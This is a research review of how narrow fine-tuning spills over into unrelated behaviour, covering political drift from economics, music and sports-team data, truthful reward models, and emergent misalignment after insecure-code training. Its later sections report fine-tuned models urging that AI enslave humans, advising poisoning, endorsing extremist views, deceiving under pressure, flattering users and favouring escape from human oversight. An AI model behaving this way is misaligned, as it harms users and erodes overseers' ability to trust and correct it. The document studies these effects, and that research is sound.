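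The fine-tuned models also had more data. They saw 200 answers four times each, while the prompted model saw five answers once. A prompt with all 200 answers would fit into GPT-4.1's context window and would show how much of the amplification comes from the number of examples. Five examples aren't always enough to move answers, even inside the training domain. Five Music-Classical answers in the prompt did not move answers on music at all, while fine-tuning moved them 0.18 to the right.

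Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. The preview would have worked well for Econ-Left, but for Econ-Right it would have predicted a model more lenient on crime, when fine-tuning produced a harsher one.

They also tried the preview on two datasets from other researchers. One trains a model to claim that it is conscious. Models fine-tuned on it expressed 20 related attitudes, such as wanting more power, in 31.5% of answers on average, compared with 27.4% for models given ten examples in a prompt. The averages are close, but the two methods differed by about 14 percentage points on individual attitudes. Wanting more power, for example, rose to 87% with the prompt and 51% with fine-tuning. The other dataset consists of insecure code. Fine-tuning on it makes models misbehave broadly, but prompting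 with it did not, so the preview missed the effect a developer would most want to know about.

### Mixing in generic answers

A developer might try to prevent spillover by adding ordinary material to the training data. Graham and colleagues retrained both economics models with 200 added generic questions on programming and everyday tasks, paired with answers from the original GPT-4.1. Econ-Left still moved clearly left on all ten subjects, but only about half as far as before. Econ-Right moved clearly right on only two, the environment and science, and its average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02.

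The team attributes the difference to GPT-4.1's own leftward lean, arguing that right-leaning training works against this lean and so loses more of its effect when diluted with generic answers. Besides diluting the training, the generic answers could pull the model back toward its usual character, including its politics, because they are samples of GPT-4.1's normal behaviour, even though they don't mention politics. Using generic answers from a different model would help separate the two effects. Part of the difference may also be chance, since there was only one training run on each side.

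The paper also reports that mixing did not change extreme left-wing output, but the figures it cites for Econ-Left, 0.88 before and 0.89 after, come from prompts that invite extreme right-wing views. Even without mixing, Econ-Left had hardly changed on those prompts.

Less spillover can also mean that the model learned less of the intended lesson. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice or on flattery, and compared how often the behaviour appeared inside and outside the training domain. After a transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, the two rates fell roughly on a straight line:

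Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and α and β are constants for each pair of domains. Changing the learning rate, the number of passes or the strength of regularisation mostly moved models along the same line. These changes reduced spillover mainly by weakening the behaviour in the training domain too. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test mixing, but their result suggests judging it by whether a mixed model has less spillover than an unmixed one that leans equally far on economics.

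### A weaker effect in Gemma

The team repeated the experiments on Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from Google, using low-rank adaptation. Econ-Left moved 0.09 to the left and Econ-Right 0.04 to the right. Longer training and larger added matrices increased both shifts.

Gemma's Econ-Balanced, the control, moved 0.06 to the right, further than Econ-Right did. By the judge's scores, then, the right-leaning slant added nothing to the effect of balanced economics. In the forced choices, however, right-leaning training had the larger effect. Gemma picked the left-leaning option 39% of the time originally, 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training. A preference for whichever option comes first could account for part of that drop, but probably not all of it. The replication is convincing for left-leaning economics and mixed for right-leaning economics.

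The music models also behaved differently in Gemma than in GPT-4.1. All four, including the country-music one, moved left on crime, the environment and health. Music-Classical's leftward shift on the environment was 0.14, larger than in GPT-4.1, but it can't all come from the classical connoisseur because every music dataset pushed Gemma left on the environment to some extent. There was no neutral music dataset to show how much training on any kind of music would have moved the model.

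### Food safety and the tone of wellness

The food-safety experiment replaces left and right with a scale from rigorous science (0) to credulous wellness thinking (1). Three models each learned from a different set of answers to the same 100 questions. Food-Scientist gives accurate, technical answers. Food-Scientish gives accurate advice in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of wholesome food and contamination. Food-Pseudo gives false advice, such as trusting your senses over a thermometer. The middle version is meant to show the effect of changing the tone without adding false content.

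| Subject | GPT-4.1 score | Food-Scientist | Food-Scientish | Food-Pseudo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Other science | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| Religion | 0.16 | −0.12 | +0.44 | +0.81 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.53 | +0.71 |
| Financial decisions | 0.33 | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.58 |
| Hobbies and games (control) | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

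The shifts are much larger than on the political scale but less informative, because the judge's instructions are to rate style, including warm or aspirational language, and not correctness. A model that learned to write like a wellness magazine will score as credulous on any subject, and Food-Scientish moved further on architecture than on health. Scores on the control questions about hobbies moved by 0.27, whereas they hardly moved on the political scale. For Food-Scientish, the table therefore mostly measures how far a tone spreads across subjects.

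A second test gets closer to beliefs. In 40 prompts, users describe dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and a judge scores how firmly the model pushes back, from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, Food-Scientist 0.82, Food-Scientish 0.58 and Food-Pseudo 0.10. The wellness voice alone lowered the score by 0.24 from Food-Scientist to Food-Scientish, and false content lowered it by another 0.48, about twice as much, in Food-Pseudo. The model trained to sell supplements, using only claims with research support, scored 0.59, close to Food-Scientish.

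Tone and content aren't perfectly separated. In the one set of answers the paper prints, the scientific version explains that *Listeria* can grow in a refrigerator and gives figures for acidity, while the wellness version leaves both out. Food-Scientish may push back less partly because it learned to give less technical detail. Food-Pseudo also lost 16 points in mathematics, which suggests that its training changed more than its attitude to science.

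### Extreme answers

Some of the fine-tuned models endorsed claims about race and intelligence or defended political violence, although nothing in the economics or music data resembles either. On eight open questions about what the model thinks of a group of people, 28% of Econ-Right's answers and 51% of Music-Right's were extreme, compared with none of GPT-4.1's.

Another 85 prompts invited extreme right-wing views more strongly. On these, GPT-4.1 scored 0.14 for extremity, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and Econ-Right 0.40. More than half of Econ-Right's increase over GPT-4.1 was therefore again present in the control, Econ-Balanced. Training on dry academic prose may lead a model to discuss a hateful premise as if it were an ordinary research question, whatever the slant of the economics.

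### Did the models learn a persona?

Graham and colleagues think that personas account for part of the spillover: the training answers imply a certain kind of author, and the model adopts that author's opinions on other topics. Econ-Right fits this idea well. It engaged with claims about race when a question put them in academic terms but resisted conspiracy theories, as a right-leaning professor might. A general move toward the far right would have made it more receptive to both. Econ-Right also scored 0.82 for pushing back against delusions, slightly higher than GPT-4.1, while the right-leaning business model, which had a similar slant but a different voice, scored 0.51. Food-Pseudo agreed with claims that challenge the mainstream, whether they came from the left or the right.

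A single left-right direction inside the model would explain these results less well, since changing it should shift the model's views on most subjects the same way. It could still explain much of the regular pattern in the economics models, so both explanations may be partly right. The general political neurons found after training on IdeoINST are a candidate for such a direction.

The persona explanation can fit almost any result after the fact. The paper lists relationships and the environment among the subjects on which Music-Classical's professor holds left-leaning views. But its table shows that the model moved 0.19 to the right on relationships, the model's largest shift on any of the ten subjects. If a professor persona can account for a shift in either direction, the shift is not evidence for the persona. In a fairer test, people would read the training answers and guess the author's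 views on each subject before their guesses were compared with the model's shifts.

Graham and colleagues did not look inside the network for a persona, and they write on their conference poster that they "don't really know the mechanism yet". There is some evidence from related cases. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every system prompt, plus local personas tied to particular prompts. They trained 120 models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under one of 15 system prompts. The closer the training prompt's internal representation was to the default one, the more the behaviour spread to other prompts (correlation 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B).

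They also intervened by first training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, and then teaching it sycophancy under that prompt. Sycophancy was then 6 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others, compared with 26 points when they skipped the first step.

The economics and music models had no system prompt during training, so on this account the training changed their default persona, and the new opinions should persist under many different instructions. Zhao and colleagues measured spread between system prompts, not between subjects, so their result could explain why Econ-Right's opinions would survive a new system prompt, but not why training on answers about taxes changes answers about prisons. It also does not explain why spillover in free text was weaker with an assistant tone, since the team trained both versions without a system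 prompt.

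## Training on sports teams and on truthfulness

The country-music answers that moved GPT-4.1 to the right at least sounded as if a particular kind of person had given them. Two other experiments used training data with even less politics in it, one with the names of sports teams and the other with true and false statements about things like museums and rivers. Neither produced the result the researchers expected. Models trained on teams from different regions changed in much the same way. Models trained to prefer true statements also came to prefer left-leaning ones.

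### Favourite teams from the coasts and the South

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with low-rank adaptation. In every training example, the user asks "What's your favorite sports team?" and the model replies with only a team's name, such as "Clemson football". Terry trained one copy on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states and the other on 99 naming teams from the American South. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative, matching the regions' reputations. Terry doesn't explain how teams from states such as Florida, which are both coastal and Southern, were assigned. Any teams in both datasets would make the models more alike.

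Terry chose nine questions in advance, all answered on a scale from 0 to 9. Eight asked how much the model supported gay marriage, abortion, immigration, the Second Amendment, the immigration agency ICE, spending on social welfare, and each of the two main parties. The ninth asked how big a problem it thought climate change was. Terry took the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and rescaled them to add up to one, instead of sampling answers. There are ten possible ratings, so this can leave out half of them when a model is very undecided.

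On eight of the nine questions, the original model put more than 95% of the probability on a single rating. Both fine-tuned models spread their probability over several ratings, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. They often rated ICE at 0, where the original gave it a 5, and occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always gave it a 9. But the coastal and Southern models gave similar ratings on most questions, and neither had an overall partisan lean. Compared with the original, both expressed more support for the Second Amendment, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one.

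At least one language model associates teams with politics. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), users introduced themselves as fans of various football teams and made requests that ChatGPT might refuse. Its refusals for Dallas Cowboys fans, who are among the most conservative in the league, resembled its refusals for users who said they were conservative. But that experiment tested what ChatGPT infers about a user, whereas Terry trained a model to act as a fan. Terry also didn't check whether Qwen made the same association before training, for example by asking the original model to guess a Clemson fan's politics. Without that check, we don't know whether there was an association for the training to transfer.

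### Incoherence or a new habit of giving opinions

To test whether the models could defend their new positions, Terry took ratings that differed sharply from the original model's, presented each one as the model's own answer, and asked for an explanation 50 times. The original Qwen, serving as the LLM judge, sorted the explanations into five categories: real justifications, claims to have meant a different number, arguments against the model's own rating, evasions, and nonsense. When asked about its rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes replied that it did not support gay marriage, sometimes that it should have answered 9, and sometimes that marriage equality is a basic human right. The coastal model explained a 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The coastal model was less coherent than the Southern one and gave fewer justifications,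 even when Terry excluded the nonsense.

Both models had similar trouble explaining ratings that agreed with the original model's, so the trouble isn't specific to their unusual opinions. The original model nearly always gave a straightforward justification, usually after noting that an AI has no personal opinions.

Terry offers two main explanations. Fine-tuning may have damaged the models, making the wider range of ratings mostly noise. Or it may have taught them to express opinions, since every training answer states a preference and the original model usually denies having any. The ratings give some support to both. A 5 for ICE looks like a refusal to take sides, and a model trained to give opinions could well move to 0. But the original model had already taken a side on gay marriage by rating it 9, so learning to give opinions doesn't explain why that rating sometimes became a 1. Noise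 explains the change better, especially as the model sometimes retracted the 1.

Another possibility is that the models learned to vary their answers to any question about their preferences. Each model was trained on one question with almost a hundred different answers, and the best way to fit such data is to spread the probability over all of them. Varied answers would widen the ratings even if training had neither damaged the models nor given them new opinions.

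Terry trained no control model. The most useful control would be trained to give the same team names in answer to "Name a sports team", which keeps the length and variety of the answers but removes the preference. If the control's political ratings spread out just as much, learning to state opinions wasn't necessary for the spread. If its ratings stayed where they were, the stated preferences probably mattered. Questions with a correct answer between 0 and 9, such as the number of legs on a spider, would then show whether the models had become erratic in general. A model trained on favourite teams from the whole country would test separately whether the region had any effect.

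Later work makes a loss of coherence more plausible. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asks models the same questions repeatedly and measures how many positions they take:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, effective number of positions = e^H

Here pₖ is the share of answers that take position k. A model that always gives the same answer has one effective position, and a model that divides its answers evenly among three has three. The study averages H over 175 questions before taking the exponential. Graham and colleagues' economics models contradicted themselves more than the original GPT-4.1 in both the academic and the assistant tone, and mixing innocuous data into the training set restored their coherence. Yet the economics models had still moved left or right, as their training data would suggest. A model can therefore become less coherent and still show a partisan shift, so incoherence alone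 isn't enough to explain why Terry's two models failed to separate.

### Rewarding true statements

The truthfulness experiment is older, from 2024, and concerns reward models. A reward model is a language model that gives an answer a score instead of writing one. Developers use the scores to train chat models, which learn to write answers that score highly, so a slant in the scores can end up in the chat model. To build a reward model, developers usually collect pairs of answers to the same question and adjust the weights to reduce

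loss = −log σ(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer))

where x is the question, r is the score, and σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss falls as the better answer pulls ahead.

Normally people decide which answer is better, and their choices mix helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, wanted to study truthfulness alone, so in their pairs the better answer was simply the true one. They used four datasets:

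- TruthfulQA, with questions that tempt models into falsehoods
- FEVER, with claims about people, places and other subjects from Wikipedia
- SciQ, with science questions
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that the team generated with GPT-4 and Gemini

MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* gives two examples of such statements, that the British Museum is in London and that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

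The team searched the datasets for political content with a list of keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets involved politics, including 35 examples about the environment in SciQ. They removed these examples before training. Their base models were three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. With four datasets, three model sizes and five random splits of the data, they did 60 training runs.

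For the political test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, called TwinViews-13k. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy will create jobs and a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning statement is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. When a small model from Google classified the statements, it gave the correct label an average probability of 0.81 for the left-leaning ones but only 0.65 for the right-leaning ones. Some of the right-leaning statements express a conservative idea in language more typical of the left.

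In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements received higher scores on average. If each side were equally likely to score higher, the left-leaning statements would do so in 11 or more combinations about 0.3% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence because all 12 combinations share the same test statements and the same family of base models.

The experiment also lacks a baseline, because a plain language model doesn't give reward scores to compare with those after training. The left lean could therefore come from any training on pairs of statements. Fulay and colleagues could check this by training a copy to prefer the false statements. If that copy leaned right, the preference for truth would be the cause of the original lean, but if it also leaned left, the cause would be something else.

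### Topics where the lean weakened or reversed

Fulay and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of political lean by topic, for their truthful models and for three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. Each number in the table is the sum of the overall effect and the effect for that topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the order and the signs are comparable.

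| Topic | Truthful models | Ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Income inequality | −0.07 | −0.38 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Education | +0.02 | −0.41 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

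On the other five topics, including gun control and the minimum wage, the truthful models were within 0.05 of zero. They leaned further left on four other topics than on climate, although the paper's summary names climate among the topics with an especially strong lean. The summary's description is true of the ordinary reward models. The truthful models preferred the right-leaning side on the death penalty more strongly than they preferred the left-leaning side on LGBTQ+ rights.

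### Where the lean could come from

The political pattern may come partly from style. If false statements in the training data contain more words like "not", and right-leaning statements do too, a model could penalise both for the same reason. To test this, the team trained a much simpler classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, it showed a political pattern similar to that of the reward models, so style is the most likely explanation there. On the other three datasets, its pattern had no clear relation to that of the reward models. This rules out simple differences in wording for those three, but a language model could still be picking up subtler differences that the classifier would miss, such as a confident or optimistic tone.

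The lean could also come from Pythia's pretraining text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the Pile, the dataset used to pretrain Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.55 to 1, although about 94% of the documents were neither. If left-leaning views appear more often in factually accurate prose, a model that learns to reward such prose will reward the views as well. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the training text at 0.88 on average. The explanation is reasonable, but its support is weakest for the Pythia models used in the experiment. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because it gave many invalid answers. Pythia also slightly favoured restrictive migration policy, while the truthful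 reward models preferred left-leaning statements on immigration.

Reward models keep some values from the models they start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference remained when both learned from the same preference data. All the truthful models started from Pythia, so repeating the truthfulness experiment with other base models would show how much of their lean comes from Pythia.

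The choice of test also matters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 survey questions. The models most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education, which is not what one would usually expect of left-leaning models. Yet two of the seven, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, had preferred left-leaning statements in TwinViews. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because people in these groups hold varied views and many of the survey questions aren't partisan. But a reward model can evidently prefer left-leaning statements in paired comparisons without resembling left-leaning people in general.

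The closest later parallel doesn't use reward models. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. They used thousands of uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, then applied the probes to disputed claims about subjects such as climate change, the COVID-19 pandemic and election fraud. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main probe gave claims that liberals tend to endorse a median probability of 86% of being true. This is partly accuracy, since some of the conservative claims, such as massive voter fraud in 2020, are false. But when the researchers used a one-sentence system prompt to instruct the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the median for the same claims fell well below 50%. The link between truth and liberal claims therefore appears in a newer model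 and with a different method, but it depends on the persona the model has adopted.

Evidence on whether larger models lean further left is mixed. Fulay and colleagues found that their larger models usually did, and Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found the same for chat models on the German Wahl-O-Mat in *Large Means Left*. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that size had little effect among open chat models.

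The sports and truthfulness experiments suggest that human associations are an unreliable guide to spillover. The Southern model didn't become more conservative than the coastal one, even though Americans associate Southern teams with conservatism. Training on facts about subjects like the Danube produced models with a preference about labour unions, which few people would expect. A developer who tested only for the side effects that seemed likely would have looked for a regional split in Terry's models, found none, and missed that both had come to oppose ICE.

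### Whether honesty and harmlessness require a left lean

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, bases a broader argument partly on the truthfulness result. Companies train chat models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff argues that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat this lean as a defect are therefore in effect arguing against alignment.

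The argument from honesty is that an honest model follows the evidence and expert consensus, so it will reject climate denial and false claims about vaccines, which are more common on the far right. It could look neutral only by giving fringe claims equal weight. The argument from harmlessness is that rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion reflect concern about harm and fairness, the moral values that liberals stress most. Companies' guidelines contain no comparable rules about loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives.

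The argument from honesty is convincing for disputes about facts, but it is a much weaker explanation of what Fulay and colleagues found. Hagendorff attributes their result to scientific consensus on issues like climate and public health. If that were the cause, the truthful models should have leaned furthest left on climate and clearly left on healthcare. Instead they leaned furthest left on labour unions and hardly leaned at all on healthcare. Many TwinViews statements also concern what a government should do, such as whether the law should require paid family leave, which no science dataset can settle. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wants AI systems to be accurate about facts and neutral on lawful normative views, and the argument from honesty doesn't show that a model can't be both.

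The argument from harmlessness fits existing chat models better, but it depends on what developers count as harm. Hagendorff grants that a "right-wing alignment" could put more weight on community, authority and sacredness, but replies that current work on alignment doesn't consider these values. The lean therefore results from guidelines that companies chose and could change. A defender could answer that a model trained to respect authority would sometimes have to accept harm to individuals, and so shouldn't be called harmless. That disagreement is about ethics, so measuring a model can't settle it.

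Hagendorff also holds that the lean comes from the later stages of training, not from the internet text that models learn from first. *Only a Little to the Left* supports this, since its base models scored near zero and their chat versions scored clearly to the left. But Ceron and colleagues found a left lean in the base version of Olmo 3, an open model. A base model can also score near zero because its answers conflict, as in Rozado's tests. In the example conversations that turned Olmo 3 into a chat model, left-leaning texts outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. This is only a correlation, but if the imbalance causes the lean, developers could reduce the lean by choosing different examples, without making the model less honest or less harmless.

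A model's political lean can also shift after training, depending on who seems to be asking. The six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* leaned left by default on three tests. They moved strongly to the right when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and those that had leaned furthest left moved the most. Hagendorff could call this flattery, and so a failure of honesty, but that reply doesn't work for models that decline to answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues that developers can't remove political bias entirely, but also reports that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions in two political quizzes. Refusing to take a side on taxes is neither dishonest nor harmful, though some users would find it unhelpful.

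## Which kinds of misbehaviour spread after narrow harmful training

The training data in the earlier experiments was mostly harmless in itself, apart from the false advice on food safety. Harmful data can have much worse side effects. For example, a model trained to write unsafe code may start giving dangerous advice to people who never mention programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears outside a narrow task's domain after a model is fine-tuned on that task.

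### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found the effect by accident while testing whether models can describe their own habits, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they asked the new model to rate itself out of 100, it gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment. They then asked it open questions to see whether the alignment rating matched its behaviour. The model wrote that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to poison him.

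Nature published the study in January 2026. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, so the training strongly affected the behaviour it targeted. The model also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions the rate was only 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine, so the size of this effect depends heavily on which questions researchers ask.

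The team trained two control models, and neither showed misalignment (The Decoder, *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*). One learned from secure code written for the same prompts. The other learned from the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but with prompts in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Giordani (2025) also notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that neither control dataset produced the effect.

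Training on insecure code alone is therefore not enough to make misbehaviour spread. Evans concludes that the intention behind the code matters, which fits the idea that the model learns to play a malicious character. But the educational request also makes the insecure code easier to predict. Fine-tuning changes the weights more when the model assigns the training answers low probability, and GPT-4o rarely writes insecure code unless asked, so the educational dataset may have changed the model less. Training both versions until their weights had moved equally far would help separate the two explanations.

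The team compared the insecure-code model with "jailbroken" models, which had learned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, yet it gave more malicious answers to innocent questions, so a general loss of refusals doesn't explain those answers. Harmful training had affected one kind of misbehaviour much more than another, and a single misalignment rate can't show this difference.

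### Eight behaviours measured separately

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to find out which behaviours change. It has 3,202 items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on each of 13 datasets separately, which produced 104 fine-tuned models. Nine of the datasets contain wrong answers or bad advice on subjects such as car repair, law and mathematics. The other four contain insecure code, malicious replies, flattery and political opinions.

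The team removed test questions on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad science answers got no science questions. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. Two LLM judges scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour being tested, and a score below 30 counted as misaligned. Incoherent answers did not count.

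The original models already misbehaved at very different rates, which makes plain increases hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues therefore divide each increase by the room that was left for one:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A score of 0 means no change, 1 means every counted answer shows the behaviour, and a negative score means the model improved. Mistral's Ministral-3-14B gave dangerous content in 9.7% of its answers before fine-tuning. This rate rose by an average of 58.1 percentage points across the 13 datasets. The largest possible increase was 1 − 0.097 = 0.903, so Δ = 0.581 / 0.903 = 0.643.

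The table averages the results over all eight models. The column of plain increases comes from the paper's figures for each model.

| Behaviour | What the items test | Δ | Increase in points | Δ in controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Denying a known fact under pressure | 0.43 | 21 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | Giving false answers to factual questions | 0.27 | 19 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | Guessing from stereotypes when the facts are missing | 0.24 | 21 | −0.01 |
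| Anti-human sentiment | Agreeing that AI should escape human oversight | 0.23 | 23 | 0.00 |
| Abusive content | Producing insults or hateful remarks | 0.21 | 21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | Helping with harmful or illegal requests | 0.17 | 16 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to the user's views | 0.14 | 11 | 0.00 |
| Weapons risk | Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 5 | −0.02 |

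The controls hardly changed, so the harmful answers caused most of the increases, not the prompts or the fine-tuning itself. The exception was Ministral-3-14B, which reached an overall Δ of 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset is the only control dataset that doesn't share its prompts with the harmful version.

### Deception and weapons

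Deception has by far the highest Δ, and it rose in every model except Qwen3.8-27B, whose change was too small to distinguish from zero. Much of its lead comes from the formula, which divides the increase by the room left for one. That room was small because the original models already gave deceptive answers to between 40% and 70% of these items. Google's Gemma-4-31B, for example, has a Δ of 0.425 for deception, although its rate rose by only 12 points. In percentage points, deception rose about as much as abusive content and discrimination, and slightly less than anti-human sentiment. The controls became less deceptive, so a comparison with them would probably put deception narrowly ahead again.

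Deception and hallucination are also close to what the training taught. A model that learns to give wrong answers about car repair and then gives wrong answers about history is doing the same thing on a new subject. Domingues and colleagues excluded the hallucination score for the dataset designed to teach hallucination, but kept it for the datasets of wrong answers about law or careers. The increases in discrimination and in hostility to human oversight are more surprising, because bad advice about cars doesn't resemble either.

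Weapons risk hardly spread. Its Δ was 0.176 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.080 or less in every other model. Ministral-3-14B had become far more likely to help with other dangerous requests, so its refusals did not weaken evenly. Its developers may have trained it harder to refuse questions about weapons. Or it may have answered more of these questions but given wrong answers, as the narrow training had taught it to, and the judges may have rated those answers safe because they were useless.

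Sycophancy varied widely between models, from 0.005 in Gemma-3-4B to 0.438 in Ministral-3-14B, excluding Qwen3.8-27B. It also varied by type. Models became more likely to adapt political answers to a user's stated affiliation (0.248) and to agree with a user's wrong answer (0.125). They did not become more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" (0.005), so a developer who tested only for that would have found no side effect.

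### Identical scores, different behaviour

Most studies of emergent misalignment report one number, often the share of misaligned answers to eight questions from the original experiment. Domingues and colleagues asked all 104 models these questions and found 1,317 pairs with identical scores, about a quarter of all possible pairs. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 in Δ on at least one behaviour. Among the pairs that differed this much, the largest difference was in deception for 63% and in discrimination for 21%.

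In some of these pairs, fine-tuning may have barely changed one model and changed the other in ways the eight questions miss. Averaged over the eight models, those trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the original questions, but their discrimination rose by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics answers also gave a score of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31. A low score can also hide misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found this in models that had received common remedies.

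The single score measures overall change fairly well. It had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average Δ, and pairs with identical scores typically differed by only 0.04 in that average. The eight behaviours also tend to rise together. One shared component, to which all eight contribute, explains 77.5% of the variation, and most of the rest concerns deception and weapons risk.

That 77.5% makes the spread look more even than it is. Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average profile, so the figure reflects only variation between models trained on the same data. It means that a model more susceptible than others to one behaviour is usually more susceptible to the rest. Because the subtraction removes differences between datasets, the figure can't show whether bad legal advice and insecure code lead to different kinds of misbehaviour. Earlier work at OpenAI found that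 models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to make directly harmful recommendations.

### Two models that hardly changed

| Model | Average Δ | Deception | Sycophancy | Coherent answers (points) | Ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
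| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Model size doesn't explain the order, since a model with 14 billion weights changed almost twice as much as one with 70 billion. In the original experiment, the small GPT-4o mini stayed aligned unless the researchers asked it for code, which led Evans to suggest that larger models might be more vulnerable.

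The oddest case is Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026. Its overall rate of misaligned answers rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues checked that the training had converged and that the matrices added by low-rank adaptation were active during the test. They suggest that the model's architecture may explain the result. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, while the other 48 use a state-space mechanism, which keeps a running summary of the text. The training changed the feed-forward part of all 64 layers and the attention in those 16, but not the state-space mechanism. It may therefore have had less effect on this model than on the others.

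Another result suggests that Qwen3.8-27B never learned the harmful lesson in a general form. After training on hallucinated answers, Ministral-3-14B hallucinated on almost every remaining test question (Δ = 0.995), and Llama-3.3-70B came close (0.974), but Qwen showed no increase (0.000). Training on flattery didn't make Qwen more sycophantic either. Gemma-4-31B also changed little on hallucination (0.010) and sycophancy (0.053), although it did become more deceptive across the datasets. If training barely produces the behaviour it targets, there is little to spread to other behaviours, so these two models may not be safer in any useful sense.

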